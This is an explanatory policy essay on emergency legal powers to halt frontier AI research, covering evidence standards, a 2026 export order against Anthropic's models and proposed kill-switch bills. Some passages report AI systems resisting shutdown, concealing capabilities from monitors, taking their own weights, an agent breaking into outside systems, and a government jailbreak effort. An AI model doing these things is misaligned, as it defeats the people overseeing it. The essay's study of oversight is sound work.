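A government needs a legal power to stop research that a company's own managers could pause on a hunch. Officials can use most such powers only after making a particular finding. Legislators wrote existing emergency laws for wars, floods, sanctions and unsafe products, so an official facing a possible takeoff would have to find one that applies.

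### From suspicion to proof

Suppose a health inspector is deciding whether to close a bakery. In rough order, these are the legal standards she might have to meet:

- *Reason to suspect*: she has specific facts that point to a problem, such as three sick customers who all ate there.
- *Reasonable grounds*: the facts would lead a sensible person to think contamination fairly probable. She has also found mouse droppings in the storeroom.
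- *Substantial evidence*: a reasonable person could accept the evidence as enough, even if another would not. One laboratory has found salmonella in the flour, but a second test was negative.
- *More likely than not*: the probability of contamination is above 50%.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: contamination is highly probable. Lawyers often think of this as about 75%, though courts don't fix a number.

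The "substantial evidence" standard is hard to place in this ranking because it is mainly a test American courts use to review someone else's decision. A judge who thinks the flour was probably clean can still uphold the closure if the inspector's conclusion was reasonable.

In the earlier worked example, the emergency order was worth issuing once a takeoff was 33% likely, but officials who had to show that a takeoff was more likely than not would have to wait until the probability passed 50%. A standard of 75% would make sense only if a mistaken order did three times as much harm as a justified one did good.

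In an emergency, the official who will give the order is usually the first person who needs convincing. Under some laws, legislators must then approve the order within days or weeks. Judges normally review it last, and only if somebody sues. They ask whether the official had the power, made the required findings and had evidence at the time that could reasonably support them, not whether the danger turned out to be real. Orders without written reasons are therefore easier to overturn, although judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

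Two rulings about Anthropic show how much depends on a statute's wording. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, barred Claude from its systems after Anthropic refused to let the model be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, that removing it was necessary for national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also declared the matter urgent.

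The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A month earlier, a California judge had set aside a parallel designation made under a statute that requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". That judge found no credible threat and considered the designation retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

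A takeoff could be over in less than the almost seven months between Hegseth's decision and the appeal ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

### Which powers could reach a frontier developer

| Power | Trigger | Who must be convinced | Measures | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: National Emergencies Act with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | An unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | The president; no set amount of evidence | Investigate, block or ban dealings in which foreigners have an interest | One year, renewable | Congress can end the emergency, subject to a veto; courts police the measures more than the emergency |
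| US: Defense Production Act | A need to promote the national defence | The president, who must also find scarcity before controlling a civilian market | Put defence orders first, direct supplies, demand information | None for each order; Congress must periodically renew most of the act | Courts, usually with deference |
| US: export controls | A national security concern about an item, its user or its use | Commerce Department officials | Require a licence at once, by private letter | None for a letter | No ordinary administrative review; companies can still argue that officials broke the constitution or exceeded their powers |
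| California: Emergency Services Act | A disaster or extreme peril beyond what local authorities can handle | The governor | Suspend regulations, commandeer property | None fixed; the legislature can end it | State courts |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 90 and 92 | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | A scientific panel, then the Commission | Evaluate the model | Set in each request for access | EU courts |
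| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | For ordering safeguards, a "serious and substantiated concern" | The Commission | Order safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None | EU courts |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency that has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | Almost anything Parliament could enact, including banning activities | 30 days, or seven without Parliament's approval | Courts can strike down the regulations |

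The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency, so a president can declare one on very little evidence. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, argues that the United States has accumulated several potentially dangerous emergency powers. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers only threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. A takeoff inside a San Francisco company doesn't obviously meet that test, though a foreign government's theft of the company's model would. IEEPA also protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, so a president can't assume that declaring an emergency makes every useful measure lawful.

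The Defense Production Act has the opposite weakness, because its trigger is broad but Congress designed it to make companies produce things, not to make them stop. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. A president might displace a training run by reserving computing power for defence work, but that would stretch the act a long way. Demanding information is a more natural use. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the act requiring developers to report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

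State emergency laws are often broader still. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let governors restrict movement and suspend regulations. California's law, which would apply at the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, lists cyberterrorism among its examples. A governor could probably find extreme peril if AI agents were shutting down hospitals, but would find that much harder to justify based on a measurement showing that AI research had doubled its pace.

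The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring more evidence for more severe measures. If an independent scientific panel has reason to suspect a risk, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", and the Commission can then test the model or demand its source code. The Commission can order new safeguards only if that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. Strangely, Article 93 does not repeat this condition for the most drastic measures, restricting or recalling a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

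Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency includes a situation that "threatens" serious damage to human welfare, for example through loss of life or disruption of energy supplies. Before making emergency regulations, a minister must be satisfied that the emergency exists or is about to occur, that the measures are necessary and proportionate, and that the need is urgent. A minister who thought a takeoff 30% likely might not be satisfied that one was about to occur, but could be satisfied that a threatening situation already existed. The act could reach Google DeepMind's research in London, but not research in California.

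Several of these powers would not cover an unreleased model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research before putting them on the market. Export controls can keep a model from foreigners, but they do not stop American staff from using it to build the next one. The British and state laws could in principle be used to halt research inside a company, but no federal power in the table clearly could.

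Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, 2026) argue that the federal government should treat security at AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Officials would be able to act earlier, and on stronger legal grounds, to improve security than to stop research, because existing emergency powers cover threats like foreign spying.

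### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Gizmodo reports that Lutnick gave the company less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

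The US Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence, and has often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither the rule nor the statute clearly justified excluding every foreign national.

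The harder legal problem was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* presents the argument that it does not, because users send a question and get an answer without receiving the model's weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on enough of Fable's answers, but the possibility of copying something has not traditionally made it an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible for some uses, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

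The evidence was also disputed. Lutnick gave no specific reasons in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the result amounted to making a cyber weapon operable and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

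Anthropic then repeated the test on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, Amazon's result had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that Fable was unusually dangerous, because an ordinary model would have produced it too. However, Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a more worrying sign, which was that a British government team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. After two more days of testing, the team's method sometimes worked for several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE thought this finding prompted the order, while Anthropic pointed to Amazon's report.

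In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He also testified that the departments of State, Defense and Energy did not have to approve such letters, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could therefore act quickly, without any official outside the department agreeing that the evidence was sufficient.

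The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future releases, according to a letter from Lutnick described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

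A short emergency order can easily end before a judge rules on it, and no court ruled on these export controls. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian engineers, sued on 23 June, claiming that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It withdrew the case after the controls were lifted (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

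This was probably the nearest real case to an emergency intervention against a takeoff. Officials acted within three days of a model's release and reversed the order within three weeks, so it was less disruptive than a long ban would have been. But they were worried about customers misusing the models, and the order would have been a poor way to slow AI research. American staff could still use the models for that research, while the order covered foreign researchers who might have helped to fix the problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks.

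It may have a more lasting effect on companies that never receive a letter. Kessler said that developers now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, threatened to use export controls against companies that did not cooperate (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Officials who back a request with such a threat can delay a model without meeting any standard of proof.

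### Acting before anyone has proved harm

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered oil refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed it to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm. The studies suggested harm but could not cleanly separate lead in exhaust fumes from lead in food, water and paint.

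In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the regulation by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that something can endanger people before it has injured anyone. He also used an approach close to the threshold rule, considering probability and severity together, so that a small chance of a great harm could count as a danger, as could a large chance of a smaller one.

The case also separates how strong the proof must be from what an official has to prove. If a minister has excellent evidence that a takeoff is 10% likely, she falls far short of proving that one is happening, but she may have enough to prove a serious danger, even under a more-likely-than-not standard. However, the EPA had published its evidence, invited comments and given refiners years to adjust, so *Ethyl* supports early regulation better than it supports a sudden, unexplained order.

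Aviation regulators had much less time in March 2019. On the 10th a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the model on the 11th because both planes were new and had come down soon after take-off. The EU followed on the 12th because its regulator could not exclude a common cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still saw no basis for a grounding that day. It grounded the model on the 13th, after wreckage and better satellite data pointed to similarities between the two flights.

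China acted on something like reason to suspect a danger, the EU acted because it could not rule one out, and the FAA waited for physical evidence linking the two crashes. Investigators later found that the same flight-control software had contributed to both. No third plane crashed in the two days between the Chinese and American decisions, but nobody could have known that in advance. If China had been wrong, its airlines would have lost some flights before resuming service.

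The ban was much harder to end than to start. The FAA did not let the plane fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. A government that halts AI research on a suspicion could likewise demand strong proof of safety before allowing a restart. It would also have less evidence than the aviation regulators had, since a takeoff might leave no wreckage to examine and there might be no earlier accident to compare it with.

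### The case for a high bar

People who want strict standards worry more about how officials will use the power afterwards than about one mistaken order. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that no specific statute or set of thresholds limits the executive when it punishes an AI company, so a future administration could target one it considered "too woke". The June order gives this worry some support. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against a company he was already fighting in court.

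The administration's other AI measures have drawn similar criticism. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June executive order relies on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described an unpublished federal framework that amounted to licensing models in practice. On 4 November, Michael promised to set out within a week or two which laws already apply to AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

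The pandemic is the usual example of emergency powers outlasting their original purpose. Michigan's governor relied partly on a 1945 law that let her extend a state of emergency indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck it down in October 2020. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers for months, and Cato considers them needlessly partisan as a result. It wants legislators to restrict governors' powers over AI before an emergency, with four limits:

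- An objective trigger. Governors would need verifiable findings, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety, or a company's internal warning that nobody else had examined, would not be enough. But an internal warning may be the only early evidence of a takeoff, and METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks.
- Approval by the legislature within a short period, such as 14 days. The governor could still act first, so this would cause no delay at the start. The danger comes later, if legislators who can't see confidential evidence let a justified order lapse.
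- A fixed expiry date, with a new vote and new evidence for every renewal. If an order successfully stopped the research, though, it would also stop the measurements that might justify extending it.
- A list of permitted measures that leaves out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property. Legislators might exclude the one measure that turned out to matter, for example taking control of a data centre, and have no time to add it.

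Cato responds to the complaint about speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours of a genuine crisis. That is true under the last three limits, but the first applies before the governor can do anything. Legislators could let a governor act for 14 days on reasonable grounds and require independent findings only for a renewal. If a 14-day order did a tenth of the harm of the emergency order in the worked example (3 instead of 30) and brought a third of the benefit (20 instead of 60), it would be worth issuing once a takeoff was 13% likely, instead of 33%.

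## Emergency triggers proposed for frontier AI

Congress could replace these powers, which were written for other purposes, with ones written for AI. Several proposals from 2026 would do this, and they differ most in what has to happen before an official can act.

### Four kinds of trigger

A safety inspector might shut down a factory boiler because it has burst, because its relief valve has jammed, because the pressure has passed a limit or because the pressure is climbing unusually fast. The triggers proposed for AI divide in the same way:

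- *Harm done*: a model has killed people or caused serious damage. Officials need a count of the harm and proof that the model caused it. This is the easiest kind to defend in court and the last to fire. It is also weak evidence of a takeoff, since a bad medical chatbot could kill ten people without speeding up AI research at all.
- *Dangerous behaviour observed*: a model has resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions or pursued a goal nobody gave it. The evidence is mostly in the company's own logs. This kind can fire before anyone is hurt, but only if somebody notices. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover that its agent had got into an Australian health portal.
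- *Capability reached*: a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done it. Officials need test results, which they could have before a model's release or even during its training. The trigger will fire too late if the tests are too easy on the model or if the model hides what it can do.
- *Speed of progress*: AI research is moving faster than a set rate. Officials need months of measurements and an agreed baseline. This is the only kind aimed directly at a takeoff, and it could fire before any model is dangerous in itself. It is also the most likely to give false alarms, because research can speed up for ordinary reasons.

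### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, combines a harm trigger with several behaviour triggers. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained a powerful model only for its own research would be exempt. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the department could broaden them.

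An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which means one of these:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission

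Only incidents involving deaths or damage have to reach a minimum size. An AI agent that deleted a customer's files to free up disk space would arguably have pursued an unintended goal, which would give the department grounds for an order.

The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and then determine that an incident "has occurred", so a strong suspicion that one is coming is not enough. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in a passage about the controls that companies may have to build. Under these graduated controls, a company might have to be able to slow a model down, cut its computing power, disable one capability, move customers to an earlier version, or suspend or shut down the model.

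An order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Anadolu Agency points out that the company would carry out the order itself, so officials would have no switch of their own. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and the department would check that it had complied.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, so a company with the minimum qualifying revenue could owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. The limit for other violations is $2 million a day. The bill does not set an expiration date for orders.

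Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face attack. To qualify, an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during a test. The outlet also reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude the unreleased model involved.

The text allows a broader reading on both points. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company have left that environment. It requires a covered company to offer a system to outsiders, but it defines a covered system only by computing power. OpenAI sells models that qualify, so the department could argue that OpenAI's unreleased models are covered too. A court might reject either argument, but Congress could settle each point by adding a sentence.

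### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident has occurred. This power would apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of the company's revenue.

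A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition is mainly a capability trigger, because the Secretary can act on what a model might do.

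The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so read literally, a risk that exists today qualifies even if the disaster is not days away. A judge might still expect some urgency, given the section's title.

The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning the company if there is no time. That order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another unless the facts have materially changed. If the company asks for a hearing within 10 days, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and decide within 30 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at the time. Every order must state the conditions that would end it.

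An order can apply to particular uses of a model, so in a takeoff the Secretary could stop a company from using it for AI research without cutting off customers. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers any later model trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by training a successor on them.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that each violation could cost up to $10 million per day, and that wilful violations would be crimes. The bill would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might rule out another order like the one against Anthropic in June, unless officials gave a different reason.

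Elsewhere the bill comes close to the threshold rule, F/(F + B). Licensed outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. To use the emergency power, the Secretary has to find that a model presents the risk, but does not have to consider whether a short order would do more good than harm.

Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, released a summary of a new version on 19 November. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would let more protective state laws survive, and that Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. According to a Politico report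 cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. None of the reported changes would let the Secretary halt research because of its speed.

Neither bill had become law at the start of December. Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends on 3 January, but the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes.

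Sponsors will have to reintroduce either bill in January if it has not passed by then. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in AI safety to create openings for legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

### Tests, waiting periods and bans

Anthropic published a legislative proposal in June. As Amodei described it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, independent testers would have to assess every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or deter the deployment of models that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to aircraft regulation. He thought stricter rules might be necessary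 once AI resembled nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

By November, Amodei wanted to go further. He listed five principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The wait would apply automatically to each new model, so no official would have to prove that anything was wrong. He also proposed a power to block training, as well as deployment, when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities.

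The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, has a narrower capability trigger. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but they could release the model anyway if the government missed the deadline. This rule gives officials a reason to work quickly, but an understaffed agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

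The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds in advance and redirecting research once AI crosses them. Redirecting research should do less harm than halting it if the alarm is false, because staff and chips keep working. It could therefore be worth doing at a lower probability of takeoff than a halt would be, as long as somebody can check that the research has changed direction.

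Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task. The ban would not depend on evidence of a takeoff. In the earlier illustration, a ban was worth imposing only if a takeoff was at least 33% likely. Supporters could reply that people would keep today's AI, so a mistaken ban would do much less harm than the illustration assumed. If it did a tenth as much, the threshold would be just under 5%.

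### If research tripled its pace without an incident

Suppose a company's research pace triples after its staff start using a model that it has not released. Nobody is hurt, and the model does what researchers ask. If this tripling had a 50% chance of happening early in a takeoff and a 5% chance otherwise, observing it would raise the probability of a takeoff from 10% to about 53%, well above the 33% at which the earlier emergency order was worth issuing. The table shows what each proposal would do in this case if it were already law.

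| Proposal | Kind of trigger | Would it fire? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Harm and behaviour | No | No covered incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Mainly capability | Probably not on speed alone | It reaches internal use, but fast research is not in itself a catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, November changes | Disclosure and audits, with no known speed trigger | No halt, but probably disclosure | Recursive self-improvement would bring new reporting duties |
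| American AI Security Act | Capability | No | The review comes before release, and looks for other dangers |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Capability | Partly | Testers could report automated research, but the government could block only deployment |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait | None needed | It would already have applied | It delays the model's first use in improving its successors |
| Amodei's blocking power | Capability compared with safeguards | Only if safeguards had fallen behind | A faster pace is a reason to check them |
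| Institute for Progress plan | Thresholds set in advance | Only if one measured research speed or automation | It would also have to cover unreleased models |
| Sanders and Casar bill | A ban | Not on speed alone | A faster pace does not show that the company is building superintelligence |

Because there is no incident, the exclusions in the Kill Switch Act do not affect this result. They would matter if the model also switched off a log of its work. That would not count as an incident in a structured test, but in real research it would probably count as concealment, if the bill covers unreleased models, and the Secretary could then order a proportionate response. The department would therefore have more power to respond to a disabled log than to a tripled pace of research, although the tripling is much stronger evidence of a takeoff.

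The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering the tripling, but the Secretary would have to connect the tripling to one of the listed dangers. The Secretary could argue that a model improving this fast could soon escape its developer's control. Test results showing that the model could get around monitoring would support this argument. A finding like METR's in the summer, that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low, would weaken it.

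Congress could fill this gap without lowering the standard for every order. It could let the Secretary restrict a model's use in AI research for 14 days if independent evaluators found that the pace of research had tripled and that more computing power did not explain the increase. If limiting the earlier 14-day order to AI research cut its harm from 3 to 1 and left its benefit at 20, the order would be worth issuing once a takeoff was about 5% likely, instead of 13%. To report in time, the evaluators would need to be working inside the company already.

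Amodei's wait could also offset most or all of the speedup in this case. If each generation of models normally takes four months and the tripled pace cuts that to 40 days, adding a wait of 60 to 90 days would bring the cycle to 100 to 130 days, close to its original length. This assumes that older models contribute little during the wait, and that the faster pace comes from more frequent generations rather than bigger advances in each one. If the company instead tripled its pace by making bigger advances every four months, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by only 50% to 75%, and the company would still progress about twice as fast as before.

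### Misuse, false security and capture

Critics of shutdown powers, including the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, worry that officials will misuse them, that the public will feel safer than it is, and that big companies will turn the rules to their advantage.

The risk of misuse is greater under the Kill Switch Act than under the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act defines an unintended goal broadly enough to cover ordinary software failures, so an administration that disliked a company could soon find a pretext for an order. Its orders also have no expiry date, and the official who issues an order decides the first appeal. The FRONTIER Act's orders expire and include reasons, but courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could lose 45 days of work to an unjustified order before any judge considered it.

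A statute with clear conditions could leave officials less room for abuse than they have now, because they can already stop a model with a private letter, as they did in June. This is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act, which would close off other routes for restricting models on the same grounds, but not for the Kill Switch Act, which would add a power without removing any. Expiry dates and a first appeal to an independent body would remove much of the risk of abuse. Anthropic's June proposal would also require protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

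A kill switch could also create false security. A company can shut down its own copies of a model, but not a stolen copy or a rival model trained abroad. One of the bill's triggers is a model that sabotages its shutdown, and by then the switch may no longer work. Still, companies need a reliable way to stop their models for many reasons besides a takeoff, and building one before an emergency restricts nobody's research. But legislators might pass the bill and think they had dealt with a takeoff, although it would not apply to a tripling of the pace.

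Regulatory capture is a risk because the largest developers have the most money and expertise to influence the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. It also describes a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, that warns of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

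The bills put most of the burden on established companies. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies that earn less than $500 million from a covered system. The FRONTIER Act requires ongoing outside assessment only of developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new competitor would fall outside both requirements for some time, although the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could still apply to it.

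Large companies might gain more by lobbying over the definitions. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about a ninth of the computing power, and no emergency order could cover the new model. Homeland Security could raise or lower the Kill Switch Act's computing threshold.

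## When a researcher should change work or go public

None of the bills before Congress would clearly let officials halt AI research because of its speed alone. An employee who notices research speeding up may therefore have to decide what to do before anyone in authority can act. She can switch to other work and usually return to her old project after a few months. She can also tell people what she has seen, but she can't withdraw a public warning.

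People often decide separately whether to change work and whether to go public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that spread around the world, but he had at first decided only to leave, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

### Changing work

Suppose a researcher is about to start a five-year study of how neural networks learn, but could instead spend six months building a test that catches AI research agents hiding their mistakes. The long project is worth 10 if no takeoff comes soon and 0 if one does, because the results would arrive too late to matter. The short one is worth 4 without a takeoff and 12 with one. Switching loses 6 if there is no takeoff and gains 12 if there is, so switching is the better choice when the probability of a takeoff is above 6/(6 + 12), or one in three. At 20%, the long project is better, with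 an expected value of 8 against 5.6.

A researcher deciding whether to continue a long project should consider the chance that a takeoff starts before the project produces results. This can be much higher than the chance that one has already begun. If she thinks a takeoff has a 10% chance of starting in each year, the chance that it starts is 41% over five years but only 19% over two. She should then give up a five-year project and keep a two-year project of the same value. She can therefore have good reason to change projects before there is any sign that a takeoff is under way.

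In the example, she would be equally good at both projects. If she lacked the skills for the short one and achieved only half as much, it would be worth 2 or 6, and the threshold would rise to 57%. She could spend a month learning the skills before deciding, which commits her to very little.

The threshold also depends on career stage. A doctoral student who drops her thesis may lose a degree as well as a project. If that adds 3 to what she loses when no takeoff comes, her threshold rises from 33% to 43%. A professor with a permanent job can put a study aside for a year and risk much less, though he may have spent decades on skills that the new work doesn't need.

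The value of the short project also depends on how many people are already doing it. If twenty others are building similar tests, her contribution during a takeoff might be worth 6 instead of 12, and she should switch only if the probability of a takeoff is above 50%. Researchers who all react to the same news can crowd into the same work, leaving nobody on the projects that would matter if the news is a false alarm. Anthropic is already moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, so an outsider may do more good on a problem the companies are neglecting.

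### Five ways to speak out

Talking to a manager is the easiest step for a researcher to reverse. She needs only an observation she can't explain, such as experiments that took a week in spring and now take a day. If there is an ordinary explanation, she can drop the matter. She may lose some goodwill, and she becomes an obvious suspect if someone later leaks the same information. But she learns what her colleagues think, which she needs to know before going further.

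She could instead speak in confidence to a regulator or an embedded evaluator. They need something specific enough to check, such as the dates of the experiments or the name of a log, but they don't need proof, because they can look for it themselves. If she is wrong, she can correct what she told them privately. The main risk to her is that her employer finds out. Officials could also overreact and harm others. In June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models within three days of their release, on evidence that Anthropic disputed.

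A joint statement can rest on evidence that is already public, so signing one doesn't have to reveal secrets. The signers share the risk, since a company will find it harder to fire thirty people than one. A researcher's signature stays on the record, although she can say later that she has changed her mind. Everyone has to accept the wording, so the statement will probably be vaguer than what any signer would have written alone.

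Before resigning and publicly explaining why, a researcher should be fairly sure that the company is acting wrongly and that she can do more about it from outside. If she resigns, she gives up her salary and any shares she does not yet own outright. She also stops seeing new evidence, so what she knows may be out of date within months. Her former team loses someone who might have objected to the next bad decision.

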